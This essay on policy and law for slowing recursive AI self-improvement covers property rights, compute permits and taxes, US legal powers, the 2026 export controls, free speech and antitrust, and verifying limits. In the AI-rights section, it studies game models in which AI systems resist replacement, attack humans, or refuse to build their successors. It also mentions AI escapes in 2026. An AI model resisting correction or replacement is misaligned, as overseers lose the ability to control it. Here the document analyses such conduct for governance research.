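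Leicht's objection is stronger against a halt to large training runs than against a wider ban. The third risk in the treaty is that researchers would switch to methods that need little compute, and Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to prevent this. A pause would not simply move the work elsewhere if governments could enforce that restriction, but if they stopped only the large data centres, the research could continue out of their sight.

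## Would stronger or weaker property rights slow AI research?

Property rights affect how much money a company can make from a discovery, whereas a research ban forbids certain discoveries. An exclusive right, such as a patent, encourages research by rewarding the company that makes a discovery, but it also slows the discovery's spread by shutting out other companies that could have used it. Weaker rights have the reverse effects, so a government that wanted to slow AI through property law would have to know which effect is larger.

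The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that there may be no general answer. Exclusive rights help fund research through monopoly profits, but they also hinder it. An innovator may have to negotiate with the owners of many overlapping patents, and secrecy leads companies to repeat each other's work.

Even without exclusive rights, a company would have reasons to do research. Copying takes time, so the company would have the discovery to itself for a while. It could also profit from something else it owns that the discovery makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company whose new technique opens up its own ore deposits. In AI, a large stock of chips could gain value in the same way. Researchers also prefer to work where they can publish, because published work builds their reputations.

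### What an AI company can own

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for up to 20 years in exchange for publishing how it works. Patents are a poor fit for algorithmic insights. American and European law exclude mathematical methods and abstract ideas as such, so an applicant has to claim a specific technical improvement. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, and anyone in a country where the owner has no patent can then use the method freely. Rivals also train their models in private data centres, where a patent owner can't easily see which methods they use. Google has held a US patent on the Transformer since 2019, yet the industry builds on that architecture.

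A trade secret doesn't have to be published and has no expiry date. The law protects valuable information as long as the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the company can sue anyone who steals it. But it can't stop others from discovering the same method independently or working it out from a product they obtained lawfully. For example, a rival that saw OpenAI's o1 and then developed a reasoning model through its own research did not break trade secret law.

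AI developers protect model outputs mainly through terms of use, because in the United States text that a model writes without human authorship gets no copyright. Leading developers usually let customers own the answers they receive but forbid them to train competing models on those answers. These terms bind only the people who accept them. If a customer posts answers online and a second company trains on them, the developer may have a claim against the customer but probably not against the second company. The developer also has little hope of enforcing its terms against foreign companies that buy access through intermediaries.

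All three protections still leave followers able to copy some of the leader's work, so stronger versions could slow them down. But stronger protections would also increase the leader's reward, so they are a poor way to slow recursive self-improvement at the company where it is furthest along.

### What compulsory publication would do

The alternative is to weaken ownership on purpose. If companies had to publish all their research, as the AI Futures Project suggests for safety research, each would pay the full cost of its discoveries but share the gains with competitors.

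Suppose a discovery costs 10 and is worth 24. A company that can keep it makes a profit of 14 and goes ahead. If a publication rule makes the company share the gains equally with three rivals, it gets 6, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't go ahead. It would do so only if the discovery were worth more than 40. The four companies together would still gain 14, so they might agree to split the cost, and each would then pay 2.5 for a gain of 6. If companies can make such agreements, a publication rule discourages fewer research projects.

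A head start also weakens the rule. The company would break even if it got about 22% of the method's value before rivals could copy it and a quarter of the rest afterward. If the method produced its value evenly over a year, that would take a head start of less than three months.

The rule would not stop cheap discoveries. If the discovery in the example cost 5 instead of 10, a share of 6 would cover it. Better AI could make many discoveries cheaper. In the growth model, doubling the software level halves the compute needed for a given amount of AI research labour. The rule would therefore discourage less research as self-improvement went on, unless ideas got harder to find just as quickly.

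Publication also speeds up everyone who reads it. The four labs in the section on information controls together find 32 different ideas a year, and publication would give every lab all 32. The last column of the table shows how far that total would have to fall before a lab had fewer ideas than under secrecy.

| Lab | Ideas a year under secrecy | Ideas a year if all publish and research continues as before | Fall in the total that cancels the gain |
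|---|---|---|---|
| A leader that finds 25 ideas | 25 | 32 | 22% |
| A follower that finds 5 ideas | 5 | 32 | 84% |
| One of four equal labs | 10 | 32 | 69% |

If compulsory publication halved the total to 16 ideas, the leader would have 36% fewer ideas than under secrecy, while each follower would have more than three times as many. The frontier would slow and the other labs would catch up. If the labs were equal, the same rule would speed them all up. So compulsory publication is most likely to slow the frontier when one company makes most of the discoveries and they are expensive to make but quick to copy.

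The rule would also give followers a large one-time boost if it made companies publish methods they already keep secret. In 2016, Bostrom expected only a small gain from releasing existing work, because so much was already public. Leading companies now keep far more secret. A single company that chose to publish would probably speed up research too, since its rivals could use its discoveries while keeping their own secret.

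A closer race between AI developers could be dangerous even if the most advanced models improved more slowly. Bostrom warns that openness about code and science could leave competitors so close that a developer using a safety method that takes time or limits performance could not win. By his reasoning, openness about safety techniques and developers' goals seems better, because it helps rivals avoid accidents without revealing how to build stronger models.

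The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research only as part of an international agreement. Publication would make the agreement easier to verify and bring more people into the debate about safety. If the United States published all its research alone, it would be giving its methods to Chinese companies, so the project limits its proposed domestic rule to safety research. It notes that this reasoning depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

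### Permits and taxes on research compute

A government could also leave ownership of discoveries unchanged and make companies pay for the right to look for them. It could issue a fixed number of tradable permits, each allowing a company to use a certain amount of compute for research. This would cap the total compute used for research and let the market set the price of a permit. Under a tax, the government would instead set the price and let companies decide how much research to do.

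Suppose an hour on a chip earns a company $2 from customers, and the company values the same hour at $6 when it uses it for research. A tax of $5 per research hour would make serving customers more profitable. If AI agents then made research twice as productive, the hour would be worth $12 to the company, or $7 after tax, and the company would move the chip back to research. Permits would instead keep the amount of research compute the same, and their price could rise to $10 an hour.

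A tax restrains research less as self-improvement makes research more valuable, unless the government keeps raising it. Permits avoid this problem, but companies could still use better methods to get more out of the permitted compute, as they can under any fixed cap. The government could also infer from a sudden rise in permit prices that companies had come to expect much more from an hour of research, perhaps before any new model appeared.

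The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a regulator unsure what a limit will cost should prefer to fix the quantity if harm rises steeply with each extra unit, and the price if harm rises slowly. This supports the earlier proposal to use a hard cap against sudden dangers and a rising tax against gradual harms.

Permits would also fix a weakness of SB 27's percentage cap, under which a rich company can do more research by buying more chips. But trading permits could speed up the leading company. Suppose three companies each receive permits for 100,000 chips, and the leader buys permits for 75,000 from each of the others. Total research compute stays the same, but the leader now has 2.5 times as much as before. With the exponent of 0.78 used in the section on compute caps, its progress would be about twice as fast. To slow the frontier, a permit system would need to limit how many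 permits one company could hold. It would also need to stop companies from saving unused permits, because saved permits would create an overhang.

### Open Global Investment

Other proposals would use property rights to reduce conflict over AI rather than to slow AI research. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) outlines a model in which ordinary companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The companies would follow the host government's safety rules, and existing corporate law would govern the rest. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", but clarifies that it is an ideal that the status quo only partly matches. He is not strongly convinced of the proposal.

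The main argument is that property law already exists and is familiar, whereas a new international institution might take years to set up. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company. A rival government could buy shares instead of resenting the project or trying to sabotage it.

Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the other classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some class C shares reserved for founders and other key parties. If 1% of a company's shares were class C and the rest class A, class C shareholders would have 91% of the votes and 1% of the profits. Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely.

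Investors would need to believe that the host government won't seize a company that becomes enormously valuable. The government could promise that it won't nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company could also place data centres in several countries. The most unusual proposed safeguard would give cryptographic keys to a group of countries, and the data centres would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending signals.

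Open investment would mainly change who gains from AI. Bostrom hopes it would make rivals a little less eager to race, but concedes that the stake currently on offer is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. A version with only one AGI company could do more to slow self-improvement, since a company with no close competitors can pause to test safeguards. But governments would help that company build its lead with subsidies, tax breaks and restrictions on competitors. The company would probably move faster until it chose to pause, and its shareholders might not want a pause.

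The host government could still halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, so this arrangement is compatible with a compute cap or a waiting period. But strong protection for investors could make such limits harder to pass. People in many countries would have money at stake, and shareholders might call a tax on research compute the kind of punitive tax the government had promised to avoid.

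### Property rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AGIs themselves should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, and their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer has a reason to replace it with a better match, and the AI has a reason to resist because its replacement wouldn't pursue the same goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

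| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If the humans are peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 from peace. Legal punishments would do little to deter the AIs, because they already expect their developers to switch them off.

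A right not to be switched off solves this only for some payoffs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to accept work for human purposes instead of fighting. The humans need more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. When a successful attack is worth 5,000, the humans can satisfy both sides by giving up 1,500 and keeping 3,500. If the attack were worth 3,999, the humans couldn't give up 1,000 and still have 3,000 left. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

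Contracts make both sides better off, so humans have a reason to keep honouring them. An AI might supply a cancer drug in return for computing power to use for its own goals. If many such exchanges added 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 5,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Peace would then be possible in this game but not guaranteed, because a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, for a payoff of 1,000, than to stay peaceful and get nothing.

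The argument also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either design 1,000 chips or inspect 100 buildings, and a human can either design one chip or inspect one building. For each inspection, the AI gives up ten chip designs and the human gives up only one. Both gain if the AI gives the human five designs in exchange for an inspection, even though the AI is better at both jobs. This doesn't ensure that the human earns enough to live on, or that the AI gains more from trading than from taking what the human owns.

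In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that depended on the property system would not rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine that system. *The case for AI property rights*, also by Assadi, applies this argument to the standard example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Such an AI could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and a revolt would put its savings at risk. Assadi concedes that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had.

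Seizing one group's property might not undermine everyone else's property rights. The United States took land from Native Americans for more than a century while its courts protected the property of settlers. AIs might likewise exclude humans from property rights and still trust each other's contracts.

Giving AIs rights is mainly meant to secure a peaceful relationship between humans and AIs, but it could also slow self-improvement a little or speed it up. If AIs spent 20% of their working time on their own goals, research effort would fall by a fifth, and progress would be about 16% slower in the growth model with λ = 0.8. Like a compute cap, this would not change whether progress accelerates. Salib's earlier argument suggests that an AI might fear being replaced, in which case it could also refuse to help build its successor. But an AI with its own money could buy compute and pay for research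 that its developer would never have approved.

### Hanson on law and shared values

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it matters more for humans and AIs to share laws than to share values. He compares choosing future AIs to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with little to sell cares less about the neighbours' opinions than about whether they respect property.

In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that powerful AIs might leave humans' property alone because members of a coalition that robbed one group would have to worry about being robbed next. A group with many ties to the rest of society would also hear early about a plan to rob it, fight back and perhaps suggest another victim. The argument is weaker if the AIs are copies of one model, since they might coordinate easily and would have less reason to fear each other.

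Hanson applies the same reasoning to a series of AIs in which each builds the next. Chalmers had suggested that people aim to build AIs with good values and prove that those values would last through every later generation. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thinks it easier and safer to let each generation pay the next to preserve particular loyalties, under legally enforced contracts. People already use pensions and trusts to make claims on younger generations. But those younger generations have never been thousands of times more capable than the older ones, and only a court that remained stronger than the AIs could enforce such a contract.

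Hanson's arrangement does not slow self-improvement. His case for it assumes slow change, in which AIs become powerful gradually and peacefully and stay integrated in society. In an intelligence explosion, a few generations of AI could pass before any had formed ties to society. A waiting period or a research cap could therefore make the arrangement more likely to work.

### Why AI may centralise ownership

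AI could also change who owns things without any change in the law. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and hard to pass on. If AI can collect and process that knowledge in one place, much of the reason for local ownership disappears.

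In one theory of property rights, contracts can't cover every future event, so ownership determines who keeps which assets if a deal collapses. For example, a café manager can learn what the neighbourhood likes. If the manager owns the café, that knowledge has value even if the deal with headquarters collapses, so the manager has more reason to acquire it. Under this theory, local ownership is better as long as the manager's knowledge can't be transferred to anyone else.

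Once AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and can coordinate all the cafés. Let g be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. Let a be the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. For two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more when

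g > 1 + 3a

If a is 0.2, any g above 1.6 is enough. Headquarters also has to be able to handle the information. For N cafés, of which headquarters can process K, the condition becomes

g > (N/K)·(1 + a·(N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and the same a, g must exceed 2.4 if headquarters can process only half of the cafés, but 1.2 if AI lets it process them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retail. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. The decline fits the theory, but it predates modern AI, and larger shops and cheaper logistics could explain much of it. They also describe forces against centralisation, including rare situations that AI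 handles badly, decisions that can't wait for a distant computer, and laws that require human judgement. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that their work "appropriately highlights" the possibility of centralisation.

The same theory applies to AI research. An experienced researcher knows which experiments are likely to fail and takes that knowledge to a new job. When AI agents run the experiments, their logs contain some of this knowledge, and the company can train later agents on those logs. The company then depends less on any one researcher and has less reason to offer researchers a share of ownership.

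Centralisation among AI companies could speed up research. If the four companies in the earlier example merged, the new owner would get the whole 24, so it would pay for the discovery that none of the four would make if they had to share the gain. It would also no longer pay for the same experiment several times. But a merged company wouldn't have to race the other three, so it would lose much less by slowing down.

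## Which legal powers exist, and what stands in their way?

Most of the limits described so far would need legal backing. The US government already has several powers over technical information, but Congress created them for nuclear weapons, patents and exports, not for AI research. The Constitution restricts what a new law could do, and antitrust law restricts what AI companies can agree to among themselves.

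### Secrecy laws and export controls

The strongest secrecy power comes from the Atomic Energy Act. It covers "restricted data", which means data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a classified document. A bomb design produced by an AI model would probably be restricted data, but a cheaper way to train a model would not be.

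*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for a scheme that would let agencies classify AI research. Congress would have to pass a new statute to create it.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts for up to a year, and the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders are in force. An inventor who breaks one can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. But the power applies only when someone seeks a patent, and AI companies mostly protect their methods as trade secrets. Even if a company received an order, it could generally keep using the method in its own data centres, because the order restricts only disclosure.

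Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a controlled item abroad. Export controls also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. An engineer in California who explains a controlled method to a Chinese colleague may therefore be exporting it to China.

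Export controls exclude published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists intend to publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. A frontier developer's secret research does not qualify, so the government could stop the company from sharing a secret method with even one foreign engineer. But the company could generally free the method from the controls by publishing it.

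The same gap affects model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted weights that anyone could download. It abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the exemption as a recognised problem without a workable solution, because nobody can control weights after their release.

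| Power | Could it reach algorithmic insights? | Could it reach model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if they concern nuclear weapons or fissile material | Possibly, if a model reveals restricted data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Yes, if the inventor applies for a patent | Unlikely |
| Export controls | Yes, until someone publishes them | Yes, until someone publishes them |

All three powers affect who can learn or receive something. None of them limits how much research an American company does with its own chips, so they would mainly slow its rivals.

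### The June 2026 test case

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

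The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The focus on cyber abilities leaves another, since a model could be very good at AI research without being an exceptional hacker.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, the company shut off both models for all customers. It had released Fable widely only that week.

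The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company agrees the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. Anthropic also complained that the directive didn't specify the security concern. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the controls on the way the company had reacted to concerns about Fable.

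The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the department has regularly sent such "is informed" letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic went further by restricting the mere use of a model, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

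It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, but a customer who asks Claude a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the training code. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have relied on the answers themselves, but finds that the letter targeted the models and that the department itself holds that potential access does not count as release. The department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items.

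Export controls allowed the government to act quickly because Congress exempted them from the usual requirement to consult the public and from most court review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

On June 26 the department let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. The controls lasted 18 days, too short for the courts to settle whether they were lawful.

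### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, but only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Adam Conner recounts these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The government influences which models need review, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Lee (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*.

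The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework exempts open models made by American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

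A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases, in a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The executive order does not require permission, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, and Anthropic had already lost access to its two best products in a single day. Conner's description fits the companies' incentives better than the official's. Conner's strongest complaint is that the standard is unpublished, which makes it hard to tell a safety decision from political favouritism.

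The system is weak against recursive self-improvement because it controls release, and a company waiting for the government's approval can keep using the new model to build the next one. The June directive did restrict use inside Anthropic, because it covered foreign employees, but American employees could still have used the models for research. Delaying release without limiting internal use would widen the gap between internal and public models, which Patel and Brinton want to prevent.

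### What Congress would have to add

Two recent Supreme Court rulings would make it harder for a president to cap research compute under existing law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a system for approving AI models would count as a major question, and they find no agency with clear authority to run one.

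The closest existing power is the Defense Production Act. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, and nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. But the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think it might let the government demand information or give approved customers priority for cloud computing. They think using it to restrict models or classify research would be too risky in court.

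Even with a new statute, an agency could take a long time to issue rules. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House may review a draft for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, on top of the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Delays this long matter because the AI Futures Project expects its 15% compute cap to gain only about a year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from the White House review. Congress could also waive the comment period or write the first limits into the statute, as California's SB 27 does. SB 27 doesn't depend on federal agencies, though Congress could override it.

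### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

The First Amendment would be the main obstacle to any law against publishing AI research. Courts presume that prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers now use the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which lets the government block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

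The government met that test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had drawn on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the explanation was restricted data. A federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly restricting the press would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could lead to nuclear war. About six months later, a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

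The decision doesn't bind other courts, and no higher court ruled on whether treating information as "born secret" is constitutional. The ruling would also be hard to extend to AI research. It concerned one article about a weapon whose effects everyone knew, whereas a paper on efficient training would lead to harm only if somebody used the method to build a stronger model and then misused it or lost control of it. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The escapes and break-ins of 2026 give the government better evidence of danger, but they don't link any particular paper to a catastrophe.

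### Is code speech?

AI researchers also share code, which courts treat differently from articles because computers can run it. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Federal rules classed such software as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish it or discuss it at conferences. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The panel's ruling covered source code, which programmers read, but not the object code that machines run. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

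Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case so that he could post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code does when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts have since upheld several restrictions on software because of its function, including a ban on distributing a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs.

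By this reasoning, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but probably not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, whereas weights are numbers that a training process produces and a machine uses. Rozenshtein (2024) makes the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, on a 2024 California bill, adds that even if the weights contained a message, no human could read it.

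Other lawyers disagree. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because people make them out of language, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that their outputs deserve protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Under these well-established protections, the government has to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow an appeal to a court, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A secret framework would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards.

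If Mark and Scher are right, a government could probably use the law to restrict the release of a terabyte of model weights, but not a short paper explaining how to train a better model, even though the paper would be harder to contain.

### Why a rule on compute is easier to defend

A cap on research compute leaves a company's staff free to publish whatever they find. Mark and Scher consider hardware to be outside the scope of the First Amendment. A waiting period has a similar advantage because it depends on a model's age, not on what anyone says.

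If a judge decided that a cap did burden speech, they would probably apply "intermediate scrutiny". The government would have to show that the cap serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. A rule that singles out particular ideas faces "strict scrutiny", which means it must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. In an article on AI outputs, Salib argues that the Constitution gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers. Chips would fit that category at least as well as AI outputs do.

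Companies could still argue that a research cap restricts speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it singled out the press. In 2011 the Court described both creating and distributing information as speech. An AI company could compare a research cap to the ink tax, because the cap would let it use its chips to serve customers but not to discover something new. The government could answer that it is concerned with what the resulting models can do, and would be even if the research produced no publications.

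That answer is more convincing if officials don't have to judge the content of each experiment. A rule that counts everything an AI company does as capability research, which Westover and Sheffield considered, would therefore be safer in court than one that requires officials to decide which scientific ideas are dangerous. A research ban like the MIRI treaty's would be the hardest to defend, because it directly restricts teaching and publishing.

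The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak, including through compulsory reports. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content was probably unconstitutional. A requirement to report chip-hours has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one to explain how a company defines hate speech, because a count of chip-hours is more plainly factual. A requirement to give an opinion about catastrophic risk would be harder to defend.

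### Why companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. If they could, they might need none of these powers. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide.

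The complaint centres on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within hours (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several companies, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

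The subscribers first have to prove that an agreement exists. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and courts require more than similar behaviour. A detailed pact would be much easier to attack. If the four companies agreed to wait 60 days before using any new model for research, they would be limiting how fast they improve their products, and safety might not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

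Amodei had anticipated the problem. His essay suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both are partly right. Companies can share safety test results or propose a law together at little risk, because antitrust law generally does not prohibit joint lobbying. But a commitment by each company to slow down if the others do needs protection.

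Instead of granting a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on how antitrust law applies to talks about AI safety. This would clarify which discussions are legally safe without giving the largest companies a general permission to cooperate, which they might use to raise prices or shut out rivals. But guidance would commit only the regulators. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses, so guidance would not have prevented the September case.

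The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Participants who follow the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. To use it to slow AI research, they would have to argue that doing so helps national defence. That argument is strained for the same reason that Mark and Scher doubt the Act's other uses.

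A statute that imposed the same cap or waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because obeying a law isn't an agreement between competitors. Until such a statute exists, a company can safely act only on its own, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait.

### How the European Union differs

The European Union's AI Act already regulates the most capable general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act exempts most research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. Like the American system, it therefore does little about a company that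 uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

European law would make some other limits easier to defend. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and scientific research but allows proportionate restrictions, so a ban on publishing a dangerous method would not face the heavy American presumption against prior restraint. EU export rules, however, exclude public information and basic research, much as American rules do. EU competition law is more flexible than American law, since companies may defend an agreement by showing that it produces benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, and that the restrictions are necessary and leave some competition in place. The companies would have to judge for themselves whether a slowdown met that test, and the same agreement could still be illegal in the United States, where most of them are based.

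## Could a limit be verified, and would rivals keep to it?

A government can inspect its own companies and take them to court, but no court has authority over rival governments, so each would want proof that the other was keeping to a limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done, such as how it trained a model or how much compute it used.

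*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and that there are no undeclared uses. The paper considers only large projects, which run thousands of chips for months. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on these projects, but many of the tools still have to be built or tested against determined cheats.

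| What inspectors check | Main tools | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether large data centres exist | Satellite images, chip sales records, intelligence | Available |
| What the chips are doing | Secure hardware, network taps, power sensors, chips refitted only to run models | Secure hardware common but not proof against a hostile state; taps in pilots; refits still to be developed |
| Which model does the research | Evaluators inside the company, lists of approved models, AI inspectors | Evaluators have worked inside Anthropic; AI inspectors are experimental |
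| What people know | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Available, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |

### Finding the chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a great deal of power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, which is long enough for satellites to photograph the site many times.

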